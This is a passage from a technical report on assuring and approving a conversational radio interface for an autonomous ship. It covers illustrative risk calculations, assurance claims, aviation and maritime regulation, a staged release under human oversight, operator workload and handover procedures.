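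The assurance case needs to define "materially" with a number. The figures below are invented. Suppose the baseline is one collision in 500 years of a ship's operation, and the authority will accept a 5 percent increase in that rate.

| Step | Assumption | Number per ship per year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 20 a day | 7,300 |
| Wrong answers that reach a caller | Residual error rate of 0.1% | 7.3 |
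| Those about a vessel close enough to matter | 1 in 10 | 0.73 |
| Those the officer acts on | 1 in 2 | 0.365 |
| Those from which neither ship recovers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000365 |

The baseline is 0.002 collisions a year, so wrong answers would increase collisions by 18 percent, well over the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to cut the residual error rate to about 0.027 percent, and would need roughly 11,000 error-free trials to support that figure instead of 3,000.

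The result depends most on the last assumption, which is also the hardest to measure. If a tenth of the wrong answers that officers act on occur in crowded water, and recovery there fails one time in 50, the added risk rises from 18 to 53 percent.

NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, has long used a seven-step cycle called TOPAZ to assess changes to air traffic operations. Analysts describe the operation, list the hazards, combine them into scenarios, judge the severity of each outcome, estimate its frequency, decide whether the risk is tolerable, and look for the weak points that contribute most to it. The designers then change the operation and the analysts repeat the cycle. For Northern Star, the weak point is recovery in crowded water. A planner that keeps more room after giving an answer might improve recovery, but better wording would do little.

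### Six supporting claims

The developer can divide the main claim into six smaller ones. It should write down a defeater for each one, meaning a finding that would make the claim unsafe to rely on. It should do this before testing, because a team that has spent a year on an interface can easily explain away an unfavorable result.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements.** The specification covers the ways a message could contribute to a collision | Hazard analysis, reviewed by ship officers and vessel traffic service staff, and compared with records of past calls | A misunderstanding in live traffic that matches no hazard on the list |
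| **Hearing.** The interface records ship names, numbers and the type of message correctly, or asks for a repeat | Tests on radio recordings from the approved waters, with errors counted separately for each kind of field | One group of speakers whose numbers it often gets wrong with high confidence |
| **Answer checking.** Wrong drafts rarely reach a caller | Planted errors, plus a study of the errors the model makes unprompted | A false answer that passed because the model and the check read the same wrong value |
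| **Human response.** Officers who hear the answers manoeuvre at least as safely as they would without them | Simulator trials with the interface, a human voice and no conversation | Ships pass closer together with the interface than without it, even when every answer was true |
| **Handover.** The remote operator takes over in time | Unannounced drills with an operator supervising the full number of ships | A second handover goes unanswered because the operator is still dealing with the first |
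| **Change control.** The ship runs only the combination of software that passed the tests | Version records for the recogniser, language model, check and planner, and a repeat of the tests after each change | The supplier has altered the model without notice |

The claims in an assurance case affect one another. If a better answer check halves the number of wrong answers, officers may come to rely on the interface more and act on 90 percent of the wrong answers instead of 50 percent. The number of wrong answers acted on would then fall by only 10 percent. A case that updates the error rate but keeps the old figure for how often officers act on wrong answers will make the interface look safer than it is.

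The case also depends on an assumption about the autonomy system, which needs an assurance case of its own. In the earlier example, a two-knot error in Marta's speed changed the real passing distance by 0.15 miles. If the autonomy system's case only supports speeds to within two knots, the interface can't reliably give passing distances to within 0.1 miles.

When someone finds a defeater, the developer can sometimes save the main claim by narrowing the operating domain, for instance by removing a port where handovers take too long. That doesn't work for the hearing claim, because if the recogniser fails for one group of speakers, their ships will still be in the area. The developer has to improve the recogniser or make it detect when its output is uncertain.

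### What a similar case for cars leaves out

The closest published comparison is *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), which offers reusable arguments for cars that use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This is a neural network that takes in camera images and a person's instructions, then produces both driving actions and a written explanation. The paper sets out the arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that links each goal to the reasoning, conditions and evidence behind it.

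Yu and colleagues begin with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is common in the car industry. Analysts ask what happens when each function fails in each driving situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result is. For a research system called SimLingo, they listed five functions and nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended the analysis to "safe events", where an instruction is harmless and the car should follow it.

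This work produced two patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. A ship's case needs the second too, because an interface that refused every request would satisfy the first. In the simulator, the interface should accept safe instructions so that the car reaches its destination without collecting penalty points. At sea, a refusal can itself be dangerous, since a tug with a long tow may only be able to get more room by asking for it.

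But both patterns address instructions given to the vehicle, while the main hazard for Northern Star is the interface's output. SimLingo also comments on its own driving, but neither pattern includes an argument that the commentary is true. The patterns also depend on classifying instructions as safe or dangerous in a given situation. This would fail for the earlier request for course 280 at maximum speed, because the course and speed were dangerous only in combination.

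In the final steps of the method, the analyst looks in the system's documents for something to support each lowest-level goal. Those steps don't include a search for evidence against the goal, which is why the column of defeaters appears above. Yu and colleagues built the SimLingo case for a car in a simulator. They leave ambiguous and adversarial language to later work, but ambiguous language is common on VHF radio.

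### Where the interface falls on EASA's scale

Aviation authorities have gone further than maritime ones in working out what an applicant must show. EASA's rules don't apply to ships, but a developer of ship systems can use the questions EASA asks. EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have over the people using them. The third column below applies this scale to Northern Star's radio.

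| Level | Division of authority | Northern Star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software gathers and analyses information without dealing with a user directly | It logs radio calls for later study |
| 1 | It assists a person, who decides | It drafts a reply, and the remote operator reads it and presses "send" |
| 2 | It acts automatically while a person oversees it and can override it | It replies by itself while the operator listens and can cut in |
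| 3 | It acts with limited human intervention in real time, or none | It replies by itself while the operator attends to five other ships |

The same software can therefore fall at any level from 1 to 3, depending on what the operator is doing. An operator responsible for six ships can't listen to every reply, and one who hears only the calls the interface hands over is closer to Level 3. A developer would still have good reason to claim Level 2, because most of EASA's guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. In its September conference paper, EASA also suggests asking applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

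EASA divides Level 2 into two parts. In human-AI cooperation (2A), the system carries out a predefined task towards the person's goal. In collaboration (2B), the person and the system share goals and can pass tasks between them as the situation changes. When EASA wrote the guidance, it found no convincing industry example of Level 2 outside research, so its scientific committee invented an example called Proxima, a co-pilot for an airliner with a single human pilot. In the example, the autopilot fails during the approach to Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly by hand while Proxima can take charge of navigation and radio communication.

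The Proxima example is one of the few places where EASA gives the person at the other end of the radio a role. The air traffic controller keeps the same duties, but knows that an AI is speaking and tells the pilot if it seems to be malfunctioning. An officer on the tanker could report an apparent malfunction only if the interface had identified itself as an AI and the officer knew how to reach the remote operator. Even then, the officer would be untrained for the task and would have to steer the ship at the same time.

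### A taxiing aircraft that answers ground control

The closest real system to a ship that answers the radio is an experimental Boeing aircraft, which Boeing and EASA have studied under a research partnership. In EASA's worked example, the aircraft lands at Seattle-Tacoma and ground control gives it a taxi clearance by ordinary voice radio. The system listens for its own flight number, works out the clearance, reads it back and asks for clarification if necessary. It then plans a route and shows it to the two pilots. Once they confirm the route and activate the system, it steers the aircraft to the gate, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. If the controller changes the clearance on the way, the system adjusts the route and reads back the change. The pilots can override it at any time.

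The system sends the readback automatically, without separate approval from the pilots. They have therefore given up part of their authority for that step, which is a feature of Level 2B. The example still classifies the whole system as Level 2A, on the grounds that a system belongs to the level it resembles most and one or two features of a higher level shouldn't move it up.

That is sensible for classifying an aircraft, but it gives little weight to the step that matters most here. Suppose the clearance requires the aircraft to stop before a runway, and the system reads this back correctly but plans a route straight across. The controller hears a correct readback and turns to another aircraft. Only the pilots can then catch the mistake, by looking at the displayed route. An answer check could compare the readback with the planned route before transmission and block any readback that didn't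 match.

Boeing's team used STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to assign responsibilities. The pilots tell the controller what the aircraft is doing, and the machine reads back what it is going to do. The team treats the pilots as the primary users and contact with air traffic control as secondary for now. EASA's account does not include error rates for the radio exchange.

Only part of the case transfers to ships. A ground controller is trained to listen to readbacks, expects fixed wording, and has authority over every aircraft on the taxiway. The aircraft also has two pilots on board who have nothing else to steer. Northern Star has nobody on its bridge, and the officer on the other ship may be hearing a machine for the first time.

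### EASA's three documents and language models

None of EASA's AI documents is binding yet. They differ in how close they are to becoming law and in what they cover.

| Document | Standing in October 2026 | Levels | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Voluntary guidance | 1 and 2 | Left to a later issue |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal for detailed specifications | 1 and 2 | Left to a later extension |
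| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance, closed for comments on 12 August | Adds 3 | In scope, with limits |

Issue 02 gives developers an early view of what EASA may expect, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It was also the starting point for rulemaking, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The resulting proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists generative AI among the techniques that EASA will add later. A developer could therefore use the proposal as a guide for a speech recogniser but not for the language model that drafts the replies.

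The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to incorporate it into the rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal does not appear to have come out by early October, and EASA's September list of recent work includes only the first. Until EASA adopts both, applicants have to agree the terms of approval project by project. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) notes that EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, which would suit an interface that helps maintenance staff sooner than one that talks to controllers.

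The table's entry on language models in proposed Issue 03 relies on the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a secondary source whose details call for caution. The post also describes two ideas in the draft that would matter for ships. An applicant could lower the required assurance by one level by showing that the AI makes the whole operation safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. At Level 3, an independent oversight system could do part of the monitoring that a human would otherwise do.

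### Learning assurance and a model bought from a supplier

With conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so EASA asks for different evidence, which it calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show that the data are accurate and represent the operating conditions, that training gives similar results when repeated, and that the finished model works on data not used in training.

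EASA works through an example of a network that finds a runway in camera images and guides a landing. One group prepares the training data and a separate group prepares the test data, which the developers can't see. Several people label the images independently. The developers train the network repeatedly on different parts of the data to show that it doesn't depend on a small part of the data. When an image looks unlike anything in the training data, or the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is high, the system switches off its guidance.

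A team could do all of this for a marine speech recogniser. The developers of marFM, for example, chose their own radio recordings and know what is in them. They could add more speakers from an under-represented group and retrain it.

Much of this evidence is unavailable for a supplier's general-purpose language model. Northern Star's developer can't inspect the original training data or repeat the training, and can't be sure that the published test questions weren't in that data. It can write new tests, keep the model at one version, record every draft, and restrict the job the model does. These steps provide evidence of how the model performs in one role, but little evidence of why it performs that way or where it will stop doing so.

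### Ships: what binds and what does not

The binding international rules for Northern Star are still those written for crewed ships, including the collision regulations and the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Chapter IV of SOLAS, which covers radio, requires a ship to keep watch on distress frequencies and to carry people qualified in distress and safety communication. A conversational interface can't hold a radio operator's certificate, so a flag state that approves an uncrewed ship has to decide how staff ashore will satisfy the requirement for qualified people on board.

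IMO's MASS Code remains voluntary. The U.S. Coast Guard describes it as a goal-based framework that supplements SOLAS for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. An applicant can choose how to meet a goal but must convince the flag state that the method works. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, based on an advanced draft, explains that the Code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have a crew aboard. Marine Link's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* (2026) reports that the draft had separate chapters on topics including safety of navigation, connectivity and remote operations.

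The part of the Code most relevant to radio calls for a remote control station with access to the ship's communications. To show that handover meets this requirement, a developer would have to demonstrate that the operator can hear the same channel as the interface, silence the interface and take over mid-conversation, and that a lost data link doesn't leave the interface transmitting with nobody able to stop it. The requirement includes no test of whether a synthetic voice gives true answers, so the developer would have to support that claim with its own assurance case, under the Code's general provisions on risk assessment and software.

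The rules may still change in response to experience. IMO plans to re-establish its working group in December 2026 to design an experience-building phase in which states try out the voluntary Code. Work on the mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force in 2032. If states report only collisions and equipment failures during this phase, IMO will learn almost nothing about conversation. They would also need to report cases in which a caller misunderstood an automated ship but no accident followed.

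Classification societies write technical rules, survey ships against them, and often carry out inspections for flag states. DNV, based in Norway, has published a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships (DNV-CG-0264) and a recommended practice on assuring AI-enabled systems (DNV-RP-0671). Neither is law, but a shipowner may still have to follow such documents because the society can make them a condition of its certificate and an insurer may insist on the certificate. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), addressed to shipyards, owners and flag states among others, announces the Code's adoption and sets no requirements of its own.

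In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, thinks the industry has moved from fully uncrewed ships towards a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. His article is an opinion and doesn't set ABS requirements. If he is right, the first approvals will probably be for interfaces with a person close at hand, and evidence from them will do little to show whether a ship's interface can safely answer without that person.

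### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it applies to most transport only indirectly. An amending law has postponed the Act's strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product.

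A system on a ship would come under the product route if it were a safety component of equipment that needs third-party approval under EU law. But for marine equipment, aircraft, trains and motor vehicles, the Act leaves most of its high-risk duties to the separate laws on those products. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws. The duties would therefore apply to Northern Star's interface once the Commission writes them into the marine equipment rules, and the interface does not have to meet the Act's full list by August 2028. This process has already begun in aviation, where EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act.

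The December 2027 date could matter for road transport because the Act's list of purposes includes safety components used in managing road traffic. If a traffic control centre used a conversational interface to direct driverless cars around an accident, and a wrong message could endanger people, the centre and its supplier might well have the duties that apply to high-risk systems from that date. The list has no equivalent entry for vessel traffic.

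Since 2 August 2026, the provider of an AI system that talks to people has had to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This lighter duty covers systems outside the high-risk product category, and an interface that only reports a ship's plan may be one of them. An opening such as "This is an automated ship" would meet the duty and take about two seconds of radio time.

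### Can an authority approve something nobody can test completely?

Anna's call to Northern Star had 25 words. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁷⁵ strings of that length, and a developer might test a few thousand. Testing is normally incomplete for conventional software too, but a reviewer can read the code and argue that an untested input will follow the same path as a tested one. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a large language model, where changing "pass astern" to "go round the back" might change the answer.

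Sceptics can also point to aviation, where certification rules expect failures that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, under the rule of three for trials with no failures. An interface that answers questions wouldn't usually need so strict a target, but the argument still rules out testing as the only support for a function on which lives directly depend.

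EASA acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by working down from requirements, as they do with ordinary software. Innaxis, a research organisation, worked on the certification of digital assistants for aviation, and three EASA representatives took part in its opening workshop. It expected probabilistic predictions to require new risk assessment methods and liability rules. HUCAN, a European research project, set out to develop a certification approach for air traffic systems with advanced automation, along with guidance on designing systems that an authority can approve. The common direction is to limit where a system operates and measure its performance there, without trying to prove that it is right everywhere.

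Engineers usually reply that nobody has to certify the language model. They can treat every draft as suspect, check it with a small piece of conventional software, and certify that software instead. At Northern Star, this software is the answer check. If it lets through only statements that match the plan, the model's behaviour on the other 10⁷⁵ inputs no longer matters. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on the output unverified.

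This reply is strong when the system permits few messages. With 50 sentence patterns and a handful of fields, engineers can examine every pattern, test the limits of every field, and show that a draft with the wrong side or distance will not be sent. An authority could reasonably approve that part of the system on the same basis as other software.

An assurance argument that relies on software to check each message works best with fixed sentences, which have the least need for a language model, and gets weaker as the conversation becomes freer. To check "I'll tuck in behind you once you're past the buoy", the software has to interpret the idiom, work out which buoy is meant, and recognise the condition. It then needs much of the ability that made the language model hard to certify.

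The checker also runs too late to correct a misunderstood question. Suppose Marta's officer asks whether Northern Star will pass behind a third ship, and the interface takes this as a question about Marta. The answer "I will pass 0.6 miles behind you" is true, matches the plan and passes every test, but the officer hears it as a yes. The checker can confirm that a sentence agrees with the data, but not that the officer will draw the right conclusion from it. It also can't detect the autonomy system's mistakes about the traffic, because it relies on the same data. The assurance case covers these problems under its claims about hearing, human response and the autonomy system's data, which even a perfect checker would not support.

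Blocking a message is not always safe. A monitor on an industrial robot can usually stop the robot by cutting the power. But when the answer checker blocks a draft, the caller hears nothing, which the specification lists as a hazard. The interface can fall back on a fixed sentence or the remote operator, but the sentence may not answer the question and the operator may be busy. The checker can therefore support the claim that false answers are rare, but the claim that a useful answer arrives in time still depends on the language model and the operator.

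The reply is enough to support the answer-checking claim for an interface that reports its own ship's plan in fixed sentences, provided the check has its own source of data. It is not enough for an interface that negotiates freely, whose developer would also have to measure the language model's own errors in the waters where it will operate, down to the rate the collision calculation allows.

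## Releasing the interface in stages under human oversight

The shipping company can measure a language model's errors in real traffic only by running the interface there, and it is safest to start with the interface unable to transmit. The company can then give the interface more freedom in steps, each justified by its performance in the previous step.

### Two published proposals

In Hodne and colleagues' 2024 paper, officers found the interface less trustworthy than a human, and the paper ends with an approach to developing and introducing such interfaces safely. The researchers want to relieve the people supervising autonomous ships of VHF conversations, so an interface that always needed a human listener would not meet that aim. Of the three faults they found, the missing connection to an autonomy system is the one to fix before any release, because nobody can score an answer as true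 or false without the ship's real plan.

Nakilcioglu proposes tiered levels of autonomy for digital radio communication and stresses that a person should supervise it. The paper also includes a development roadmap and ways to evaluate each module of the system. It makes sense to evaluate radio communication separately from steering, because a ship may avoid collisions well even if its radio messages describe its manoeuvres badly.

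The four stages below are a synthesis rather than a scheme from either paper, and their figures are illustrative. They follow the general advice of *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*. This article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF recommends accepting AI on ships step by step, starting with systems that support a human's decisions.

### Who may speak at each stage

| Stage | Who speaks to callers | Evidence needed to enter | Events that force a return | Who approves entry |
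|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The remote operator. The interface writes drafts but has no access to the transmitter | Passes in software and simulator tests | The interface transmits anything | The shipping company |
| Approval | The interface, after the operator has read the draft and pressed "send" | 3,000 drafts in shadow operation with no false statement getting past the answer check | A false answer about a nearby ship goes out, or operators catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | The company and the flag state |
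| Supervised speech | The interface, while the operator listens and can cut in | 11,000 further drafts with no false statement getting past the check | A false answer about a nearby ship, or a call that the operator could not hear | The company and the flag state |
| Unattended use | The interface for reports of the ship's plan, in a limited operating domain. The operator for everything else | Simulator trials in which officers manoeuvre at least as safely with the interface, and handover drills answered within 15 seconds | A false answer about a nearby ship, an unanswered handover, or too many smaller errors | The flag state, after an independent assessment |

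Approval corresponds to Level 1 on EASA's scale of authority, supervised speech to Level 2, and unattended use to Level 3. The 3,000 clean drafts support an error rate of about 0.1 percent, and the 11,000 support a rate of about 0.027 percent. These are the targets in the earlier calculations. Six ships with 20 calls a day each would produce 3,000 drafts in 25 days and 11,000 in about three months. If only half the calls fall within the operating domain, both periods double.

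Several people must agree before a ship moves to a later stage, but the remote operator or the ship's master should each be able to return it to the approval stage alone and immediately. Neither should have to give a reason, because someone who expects to justify an interruption may hesitate. If the fault is in software that all six ships run, all six return to the approval stage.

Under the rules in the table, only some wrong answers send the interface back for approval, because almost no interface could go long without an error. With an error rate of 0.027 percent, the interfaces on six ships would together give about one wrong answer a month. If one wrong answer in ten concerns a vessel close enough to matter, these serious errors would occur about ten months apart. The company can return the interface to approval after each serious error and limit the number of smaller ones.

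In aviation, the Georgia Tech team has also started with a system that listens but does not speak. AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF* lists calls generated by the aircraft as a later development. Developers can't learn from listening alone how callers would react to the interface's answers, because callers hear only the human's answers during shadow operation.

### How much of the operator's time each stage takes

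Suppose six ships in busy waters each receive four calls an hour, and each call lasts 90 seconds. An operator who answers them all spends 36 minutes of every hour on the radio (24 calls × 90 seconds), which leaves four minutes per ship for everything else. If the interface drafts one reply per call and the operator approves it in 15 seconds, radio work takes 6 minutes an hour.

Calls don't arrive neatly one after another. If they arrive at random, and a call that finds the operator busy goes unanswered, then:

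Share of calls that find the operator busy = *a* / (1 + *a*)

Here *a* is the number of hours of work that arrive per hour. For answering calls in person, *a* is 0.6, and 0.6/1.6 is about 38 percent. For approving drafts, *a* is 0.1, and 0.1/1.1 is about 9 percent.

| The operator's task | Time per call | Minutes per hour | Calls that find the operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every call | 90 seconds | 36 | 38% |
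| Approve one draft per call | 15 seconds | 6 | 9% |
| Hear the question, then approve one draft | 25 seconds | 10 | 14% |
| Approve three drafts per call | 45 seconds | 18 | 23% |
| Listen to the whole call during supervised speech | 90 seconds | 36 | 38% |
| Take over one call in five during unattended use | 90 seconds for those calls | 7 | 11% |

Supervised speech takes as much of the operator's time as answering every call. Keeping the share of calls that arrive while the operator is busy down to 9 percent would limit the operator to one ship. A company that planned for six ships per operator will therefore be tempted to shorten or skip this stage. It could instead have the interface tell a second caller to stand by until the operator is free to listen.

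An operator who only listens also gives less protection than one who approves answers before they are spoken. Northern Star's answer to Marta takes about 12 seconds to say, and its last words are "behind you". If the interface said "ahead of you" instead, the officer would hear the error at the same time as the operator, who could only correct it afterwards. The stage is still useful because it tests the interface at its real speed, without the pause for approval, while the operator is ready to correct errors.

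If callers waited instead of giving up, the share who found a human operator working alone busy would rise from 38 percent to about 60 percent, and they would wait nearly two minutes on average. Two ships on the crossing courses described earlier would get almost a kilometre closer in that time. If the operator instead took 15 seconds to approve each draft, 10 percent of drafts would wait, for about 8 seconds on average.

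Four calls per ship an hour is heavy traffic. At 20 calls a day each, six ships produce only five calls an hour. An operator could answer all five personally in under 8 minutes, and about 11 percent of calls would arrive while the operator was busy. In quiet waters, the work the interface saves may not justify the risk of a wrong answer.

All these figures assume that calls on different ships are independent, which is unlikely in bad weather. If the operating domain requires visibility above two miles and fog covers all six ships, every call goes to the operator. The operator's load then rises from 7 minutes an hour to at least 36, when officers have most reason to call. The company needs either a second operator on standby or a rule that the ships slow down before they enter the fog.

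### What approval adds and where it fails

Approving a draft takes 15 of the 20 seconds that the specification allows for an answer, leaving five seconds for speech recognition, drafting and the answer check. The two ships in the crossing get about 130 metres closer while the operator reads. This delay matters little with ten minutes left, but with two minutes left the operator should speak directly to the caller.

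The plan can also change while the operator is reading, so the interface has to repeat the answer check after the operator presses "send". If the figures have changed, the approval no longer counts, and the operator sees a new draft with the changes marked.

An operator who reads only the draft can't detect a misheard question, and neither can the answer check. Listening to the question first adds about ten seconds, but the operator is still far less busy than if they answered every call.

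A harder problem is that people stop checking when nearly everything they check is right. An operator who approves 24 drafts an hour sees 192 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is still wrong after the answer check, the operator sees a wrong one about once every five shifts. An operator who pressed "send" without reading would feel experienced rather than careless, because the draft would be right more than 99 times in 100.

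The company can measure how often operators catch wrong drafts by planting errors. Software inserts a simulated call with a wrong draft and blocks that draft from the radio whatever the operator does. With two planted errors a shift, 30 shifts give 60 tests. If operators catch 54 of them, their true catch rate is probably between about 80 and 96 percent. The simulated calls have to resemble real ones in timing and sound, or operators will learn to recognise them and check only those.

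The order of the two checks also affects how attentive operators are. If the answer check runs first, it removes incorrect drafts and the operator rarely sees one. If the operator reads first, 2 percent of the drafts on the screen are wrong, or about four a shift, which gives the operator a reason to keep reading. However, operators may relax because they know the software will check the drafts after them.

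Having the operator go first also lets the developer estimate how many errors both the operator and the answer check miss. Suppose the answer check catches 95 wrong drafts, the operator catches 80, and 76 are on both lists. The check has caught 76 of the operator's 80, or 95 percent. If it catches the same share of all wrong drafts, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 99 different drafts, so about one got past both. The estimate leaves out errors that both miss for the same reason, such as those caused by a wrong speed that also appears on the operator's chart.

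### Evidence from a maritime help desk

The largest published comparison of language-model drafts with people's final replies in shipping is in *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts in Responding to Stakeholder* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024), a study of a written help desk at the classification society DNV, conducted with the research institute SINTEF. Ship managers write in about matters such as a broken radar or an overdue survey, and DNV promises a reply within 24 hours for ships in service. Staff can click a button to request a draft. Software then finds the three most similar cases among 600,000 old ones and gives them to GPT-3.5, which writes the draft.

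Fifty-one staff members who had used the drafts answered a survey. Of these, 84 percent agreed that the language was high quality, but only 14 percent agreed that the drafts were accurate. Seventy-one percent said they tended to modify the drafts extensively, but 78 percent intended to keep using them. Some found them helpful as a starting point or for ideas about what a reply should cover.

The researchers also compared 2,306 drafts with the replies that staff sent. A later model, GPT-4o, rated their similarity at 3.63 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate mathematical measure of similarity, where 1 means the same meaning, averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.01 to nearly 1. Many drafts were close to the final reply and many others had little in common with it, which the averages don't show.

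The similarity between a draft and the message the operator sends is a poor measure of safety. A radio draft with "ahead" in place of "behind" would be almost identical to the correct reply. The score can also be high because the operator sent the draft without reading it properly, rather than because the draft was good. A company running the approval stage should therefore record how long each approval took and whether the operator opened the chart, as well as what the operator changed.

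During 42 hours of observation, the researchers noticed that staff trusted drafts more when they recognised phrases from earlier cases. On the radio, every draft would contain familiar phrases because the specification calls for them. Familiar wording could therefore make operators trust false drafts as well as true ones.

Some staff who had never used the drafts thought correcting one took longer than writing from scratch. The same could happen with radio calls. If an operator spends 15 seconds reading a draft, rejects it and then handles the 90-second call in person, the draft has only added work. If 10 percent of drafts end this way, the operator's load rises from 6 to 9.6 minutes an hour, which is still a large saving. If 70 percent do, the load rises to about 31 minutes, and most of the saving disappears.

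GPT-3.5 was already old when the study began, and the drafts could not use attached documents. The error rates would probably be different with a model from 2026, and they are weak evidence about radio, where answers are shorter and software can compare them with a plan. The journal version, *Using LLM-generated draft replies to support human experts in responding to stakeholder* (2026), concludes that language models are not yet suitable for independent use in safety-critical settings. The evidence supports that conclusion for this help desk, but a study of a single system can't establish it for every design.

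### Handing a call to the operator

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects ships to need a human operator in the loop for a long time, and thinks one person is likely to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. That operator will often take over a call without having followed what the ship was doing in the preceding few minutes.

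The crossing illustrates a handover during unattended use. Northern Star has told Marta that it will turn to starboard at 14:06 and pass 0.6 miles behind her. At 14:05:25 Marta's officer replies, "I have engine trouble. I may have to stop." If Marta stopped at the point she would otherwise reach at about 14:10, she would be on Northern Star's new track.

1. The interface recognises at 14:05:27 that the message is outside its approved types. It passes the report of engine trouble to the planner, which now has to allow for Marta stopping, and it alerts the operator.
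2. It tells the caller at 14:05:29: "Marta, this is Northern Star. I understand that you may stop. I am calling my operator. Stand by." It does not repeat "I will pass behind you", because that may no longer be true.
3. The operator's screen shows the time left before the closest approach, followed by the reason for the handover. Below these are the officer's words as text and a recording, the ship's current plan on a chart, and everything the interface has already told Marta.
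4. The operator accepts at 14:05:40. The interface loses access to the transmitter at that moment, so that Marta never hears two voices giving different answers.
5. The operator says, "Marta, this is the operator of Northern Star," and tells the officer that the ship will slow down and stay to the west until Marta knows whether she can continue. The planner has to confirm the manoeuvre before the operator promises it.
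6. The operator enters the agreement and returns the radio to the interface. Without that entry, the interface could tell Marta a minute later that it was about to turn.

Other triggers include two rejected drafts, a repeated question, a caller who asks for a human, and too little time left for approval. SINTEF also lists complex navigation and high uncertainty in the AI model as reasons for an operator to take control, but says there is a lack of systems for measuring this uncertainty. Triggers that ordinary software can observe, such as a failed check, are therefore safer than relying on the language model to report its own uncertainty.

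If nobody accepts within 15 seconds, the alert goes to a second operator. If nobody has accepted after 30 seconds, the ships are about 260 metres closer, and the interface has to tell Marta's officer what will happen without an operator. The planner chooses a manoeuvre that is safe whether Marta stops or continues, such as slowing down, and the interface fills in a fixed template from the new plan: "No operator is available. I am reducing speed to 5 knots and keeping course 090." The officer then knows not to wait for an agreement.

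Operators will sometimes fail to answer even in a well-run control centre. In the load table, the operator received about five calls an hour during unattended use and was busy for 11 percent of them, or roughly one every two hours. If each of these counted as an unanswered handover, the ships would return to approval before the end of the first shift. The second operator therefore has to be a real person with time to spare, and the company should count a handover as unanswered only if both operators fail to accept it.

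If the data link fails, nobody ashore can stop the interface from transmitting. The interface should then send only a short list of fixed messages about the ship's course, speed and next turn, and limit how often it sends them. Silence would be safer if the interface had developed a fault, but more dangerous if only the link had failed. The flag state should choose between these options before the ship sails.

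Operators also need practice with routine calls, because those who handle only difficult ones have less idea of what a normal reply sounds like. The company could have the operator answer one routine call in ten, which would take less than four minutes an hour under the same assumptions.

### Seafarers' trust and the Lavik–Oppedal ferries

Many seafarers want automation to be introduced gradually. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik at NTNU analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Norwegian SciTech News lists twelve topics from the study, including the need for human override and for a controlled introduction. One respondent wanted a long trial period with people on board, and another wanted competent outsiders to assess safety and look critically at what the companies proposed. Aalberg was surprised at how many seafarers worried about losing their own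 skills and relying too much on the technology.

The answers concerned ship automation in general, and few of the respondents had probably dealt with a ship that uses a conversational interface. The survey shows how seafarers want automation to be introduced, but not whether introducing it gradually would make them trust it. Aalberg thinks that letting them try the systems could relieve some of their concerns. For a conversational interface, this could mean inviting officers from local ferries and tugs to call the ship in a simulator before the interface starts answering their calls at sea.

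A planned autonomous ferry service between Lavik and Oppedal, on Norway's west coast, will be an early test of staged introduction, but autonomous operation has not begun. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor without its four new* (2026) reported on 28 August that Fjord1 would take over the crossing on 1 September with existing ferries because the Turkish shipyard was late with the four new ones. Fjord1 expected the new ferries during the autumn and planned to test each one before putting it into service. By early October, there appears to have been no announcement that any had entered service.

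The automation is due later still. Fjord1 (2024) announced that the contract lists 23 functions to automate, with fully automated solutions due from 2027. According to Workboat365, automatic crossing and docking are due in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028. None of these reports mentions an interface that talks to other ships.

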